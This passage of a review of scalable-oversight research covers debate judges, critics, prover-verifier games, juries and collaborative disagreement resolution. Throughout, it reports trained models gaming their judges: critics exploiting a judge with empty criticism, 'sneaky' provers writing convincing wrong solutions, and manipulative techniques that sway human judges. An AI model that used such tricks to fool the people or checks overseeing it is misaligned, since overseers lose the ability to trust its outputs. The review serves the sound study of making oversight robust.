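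A solver could still learn from such a judge because the training compared several attempts at each problem, so right answers only had to score higher than wrong ones on average. Suppose the judge at first accepts 80% of correct solutions and 40% of wrong ones, and later accepts 30% and 5%. Its discrimination (d′) is about 1.1 both times, and correct solutions still score higher. But if 90% of the solutions are correct, the share of right verdicts falls from 78% to 36.5%. A critic can therefore greatly change a judge's response bias and still leave the solver with a usable signal, but the change does much more harm to anyone who relies on the verdicts themselves.

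Kenton and colleagues attribute the difference between the two experiments mainly to task difficulty. The Qwen model could already solve and assess most of the MATH problems, which they think is why Wells and others limited the length of its reasoning, to leave it room to improve. Kenton and colleagues used harder problems and more capable models, so the solver and the critic still had a lot to learn about mathematics. They also updated all the model's parameters.

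This is plausible, because a critic that sees mostly correct solutions has few real errors to find and can win only with empty criticism. But the word limit could explain just as much. Without a limit, Kenton and colleagues' critics also exploited the judge, and the critics in the Wells experiment could write several times as much as the longest limit allowed. Having the last word can't be the whole explanation, because the critic had it in both experiments. Repeating the Wells experiment with a 100-word limit would help separate the two explanations.

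### Retraining the judge on its attackers

Kenton and colleagues changed what the judge read but did not train it. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI instead kept retraining the judge on the arguments that fooled it, using grade-school mathematics. Their judge, called a verifier, was a smaller model that scored one solution at a time. A larger model, the prover, wrote the solutions in one of two roles. A "helpful" prover earned rewards for solutions that were correct and convincing, and a "sneaky" one for solutions that were wrong and convincing.

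In each round, the researchers first trained a new verifier to rank correct solutions above wrong ones, using solutions from the original prover and the provers of earlier rounds. Half the solutions from each prover were correct. The researchers then trained a new prover against that verifier. Every verifier started from the same model and got the same amount of training, so later verifiers differed from earlier ones only in the solutions they had learned from.

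Kirchner and colleagues tested each verifier by training new attackers against it and counting the training steps the attackers needed to find wrong solutions that the verifier scored highly. The number generally rose from round to round. It rose even for attackers whose reward rules differed from those of the provers in the verifier's training, including an attacker rewarded only for being convincing.

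Size mattered too. The researchers measured it by the computing power used to train each model before the game.

| Verifier's size relative to the prover | Result |
|---|---|
| 1/10,000 | Training was unstable and produced weak provers |
| 1/1,000 | Some attackers kept succeeding until the fourth round of retraining |
| 1/100 | After the first round of retraining, no attacker succeeded within 8,000 steps |
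| Equal | The verifier did not become more robust |

Poorly chosen training settings may explain the results for the smallest and largest verifiers. But a very small verifier may also be unable to check the solutions at all, which would fit the idea that judges need some minimum ability before debate helps them. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that when the verifier is the same size as the sneaky prover, the prover could predict the verifier's mistakes too easily.

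This is the best evidence that training can make a judge harder to exploit, because the attackers were new and only the verifier's training data had changed. An attacker with more steps or a different method might still succeed.

One failed variant suggests that a judge can learn surface features instead. Under a stricter reward rule, a prover got a fixed penalty whenever its answer didn't suit its role, however convincing the answer was. The verifiers did not become steadily harder to fool. Kirchner and colleagues think the helpful and sneaky provers quickly adopted different styles, so the verifier could tell them apart without checking the mathematics. A sneaky prover in the next round could then fool the verifier by changing its style.

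This may also help explain why mixing different debaters failed in George, Reppert and Stuhlmüller's experiment. Variety alone doesn't force a judge to check the substance of an argument. The examples also need to include wrong arguments that look as good as right ones, and training attackers against the current judge is an efficient way to produce them. Retraining on stronger models' answers helped every judge that Singh and colleagues tested. It adapts the judge to a new style, but those models weren't trained to find the judge's weaknesses.

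Kirchner and colleagues needed known answers for every problem, and they didn't test the verifier on other subjects. They expected that training on diverse subjects could carry over to subjects without known answers, but that remains a conjecture.

### Solutions that are easier to check

The game also made the helpful prover's solutions easier for people to judge. Contractors with 45 seconds per solution judged its solutions from later rounds faster and more accurately. They became less accurate on the sneaky prover's solutions, although Kirchner and colleagues warn that this result comes from a pilot study with design flaws. If the result holds up, tricks that an arguer learns against a small model may also work on people.

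Making solutions easy to check lowered accuracy. The helpful prover solved fewer problems than a model trained only to get the right answer, whose solutions eventually became almost unreadable. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) proposes using one model to solve the problem and a second, trained in the game, to translate the solution into a form that a verifier can check. This made the solutions easier to follow without lowering accuracy, but the improvement has not yet been measured with human readers.

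A translator can help both trained and untrained judges who read its output, but the benefit disappears when a judge faces an arguer who isn't trying to be clear.

### Juries and shared mistakes

Human judges also have weaknesses that arguers can exploit. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, asked 369 people to each judge one debate about who committed the crime in a detective story. In most of the debates, one side used a manipulative technique: jargon, extra length, logical fallacies, or an early claim meant to anchor the judge's view. On average, these techniques moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side using them (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2), whether that side was right or wrong. No technique had a statistically significant effect on its own.

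The researchers kept only manipulated debates that changed the verdict of at least one of six AI models and moved none of them the other way, so the average jargon-filled speech would probably have less effect. But arguers in training also keep tactics that work, so this selection makes the experiment a more realistic test of exploitation. The experiment also adds to the evidence that tricks that fool models can fool people.

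Only 30% of people correctly identified the side using the technique. Those who did chose that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else. Teaching people to recognise manipulation might therefore protect them, but Liu and colleagues asked about bias after the verdict, and people may be more willing to call a side manipulative once they have rejected it.

If judges have different weaknesses, a jury should be harder to exploit than one judge. In *What Happens When They're Smarter Than Us?*, a talk on his research at the AI Security Institute, Voudouris argues that debaters can steer an argument towards a judge's blind spots. He proposes juries as a partial remedy, which help when jurors' mistakes are fairly unrelated but can make things worse when jurors share a bias.

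Voting removes random error but not systematic error. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* draws this distinction for computer programs that consult human judges. Kenton and colleagues' judge voted eight times on every solution, and the solver still learned to exploit it.

*SLMJury* (2026) gives a formula for juries of K judges who each make mistakes at a rate ε, with an average correlation ρ between any two judges' mistakes. The variance of the jury's average error is

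(1/K) ε(1 − ε) [1 + (K − 1)ρ]

If the judges' mistakes are independent (ρ = 0), the average of ten judges has a tenth of the variance of a single judge. If ρ is 0.7, it still has 73% of that variance, and adding more judges can't bring it below 70%. Averaging doesn't change the average error rate, ε.

Correlations between AI judges can be even higher. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) estimated them at 0.94 to 0.97 in juries made up of copies of Qwen3 models. One of these models was right 46.3% of the time alone, while a jury of three copies was right 47.5% of the time and a jury of five 48.2%. Judges from different model families still made correlated mistakes when they all had the same instructions. In *SLMJury*, the best of ten three-judge juries drawn from the five strongest models was right 89.61% of the time, only 0.06 percentage points more than the best single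 judge.

The mixed juries in Carro and colleagues' experiment did better, and their judges also had different personas. Varying instructions or training may therefore matter as much as varying the models.

None of these experiments trained arguers against a jury. If each of three jurors independently falls for a given trick 10% of the time, the trick will win a majority in only 2.8% of cases. But arguers rewarded for winning majorities will look for tricks that fool two jurors at once, and even the members of a diverse jury probably share some weaknesses. Carro and colleagues note that their debaters had to defend fixed statements, so their experiment measured how juries cope with typical debates, not with the worst that a debater could construct. According to their summary, Voudouris and his co-authors consider the worst case crucial.

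### Letting the arguers resolve their disagreement

Another remedy is to leave the judge with less to decide. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, had two models look for the truth together instead of defending fixed answers. In each of up to five turns, the models identified their main disagreement and examined the evidence on it, then each model either kept its answer or adopted the other's. A weaker model then read the exchange and gave the final answer.

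They tested this on 620 expert-level questions on which the two models had initially disagreed and one of them was right.

| What the judge read | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing but the question | 19.6% |
| Debate between fixed answers | 49.2% |
| Two independent cases | 57.0% |
| Collaborative resolution | 62.1% |

With one pair of models, the researchers compared judges of different strength. Collaboration beat debate by an average of 6.3 points for the weakest judges, but trailed it by 2.8 to 3.7 points for stronger ones. The researchers suggest that strong judges can learn from a conflict that weak judges can't follow.

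The judge contributed almost nothing to these results. The two models came to agree on at least 96% of questions, and the judge accepted their agreed answer in 605 of the 607 cases the researchers checked. Weak judges gained most because the method replaced their verdicts with those of stronger models. Always trusting the stronger model in each pair would have given an average accuracy of 64.6%, slightly better than the collaboration, though a supervisor might not know in advance which model was stronger.

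Jiang and colleagues assume that the models are honest and competent, and did no training. If a developer rewarded both models whenever the judge accepted their shared answer, the models would have little reason to agree on the truth, because this judge would accept nearly anything they agreed on. The method could still be useful for honest models that make different mistakes, but it offers little protection against arguers trained to win.

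### Better judges and easier tasks

A remedy improves the judge only if the judge gives better verdicts on the same arguments. Most of these remedies instead change the arguments or how a developer combines verdicts.

| Remedy | Evidence | Does the judge improve? |
|---|---|---|
| Adding a critic | A frozen judge stayed reliable for much longer | No |
| Word limits | Critics stopped winning almost every debate | No |
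| Training provers to be clear | People judged helpful solutions faster and more accurately | No |
| Juries | Little gain when judges share mistakes; no test against trained arguers | No |
| Collaborative resolution | 62.1% accuracy, against 49.2% for debate | No |
| Retraining on new attackers | New attackers needed more steps to fool the verifier | Yes, in grade-school mathematics |

A developer who wants reliable verdicts may not care which column a remedy falls into, and could combine several. Adding a critic and limiting its length has the best evidence under sustained training, and it needs no answer key. But a frozen judge doesn't learn, so its success with a critic has no bearing on whether judging skill can be trained, and only the last row of the table addresses that question.

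Even there, the verifier may have learned something narrower than skill in weighing arguments. Fake endorsements can fool a judge in any subject, so learning to ignore them might transfer to any subject too. But removing such weaknesses only brings the judge back to the accuracy it would have had against arguers who weren't trying to fool it, and doesn't help it find an honest mistake in an unfamiliar proof.

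A version of Radhakrishnan's proposed test could measure resistance to tricks separately from skill at judging arguments. Researchers would freeze verifiers from the first and last rounds of a game played on mathematics, then train new attackers against each of them on chemistry questions. If the attackers need more steps to fool the later verifier, its resistance has transferred to chemistry. They could then give both verifiers chemistry solutions that nobody wrote to deceive them. If the later verifier is no better at telling right solutions from wrong ones, the training has taught it to resist tricks but not to judge chemistry arguments better.
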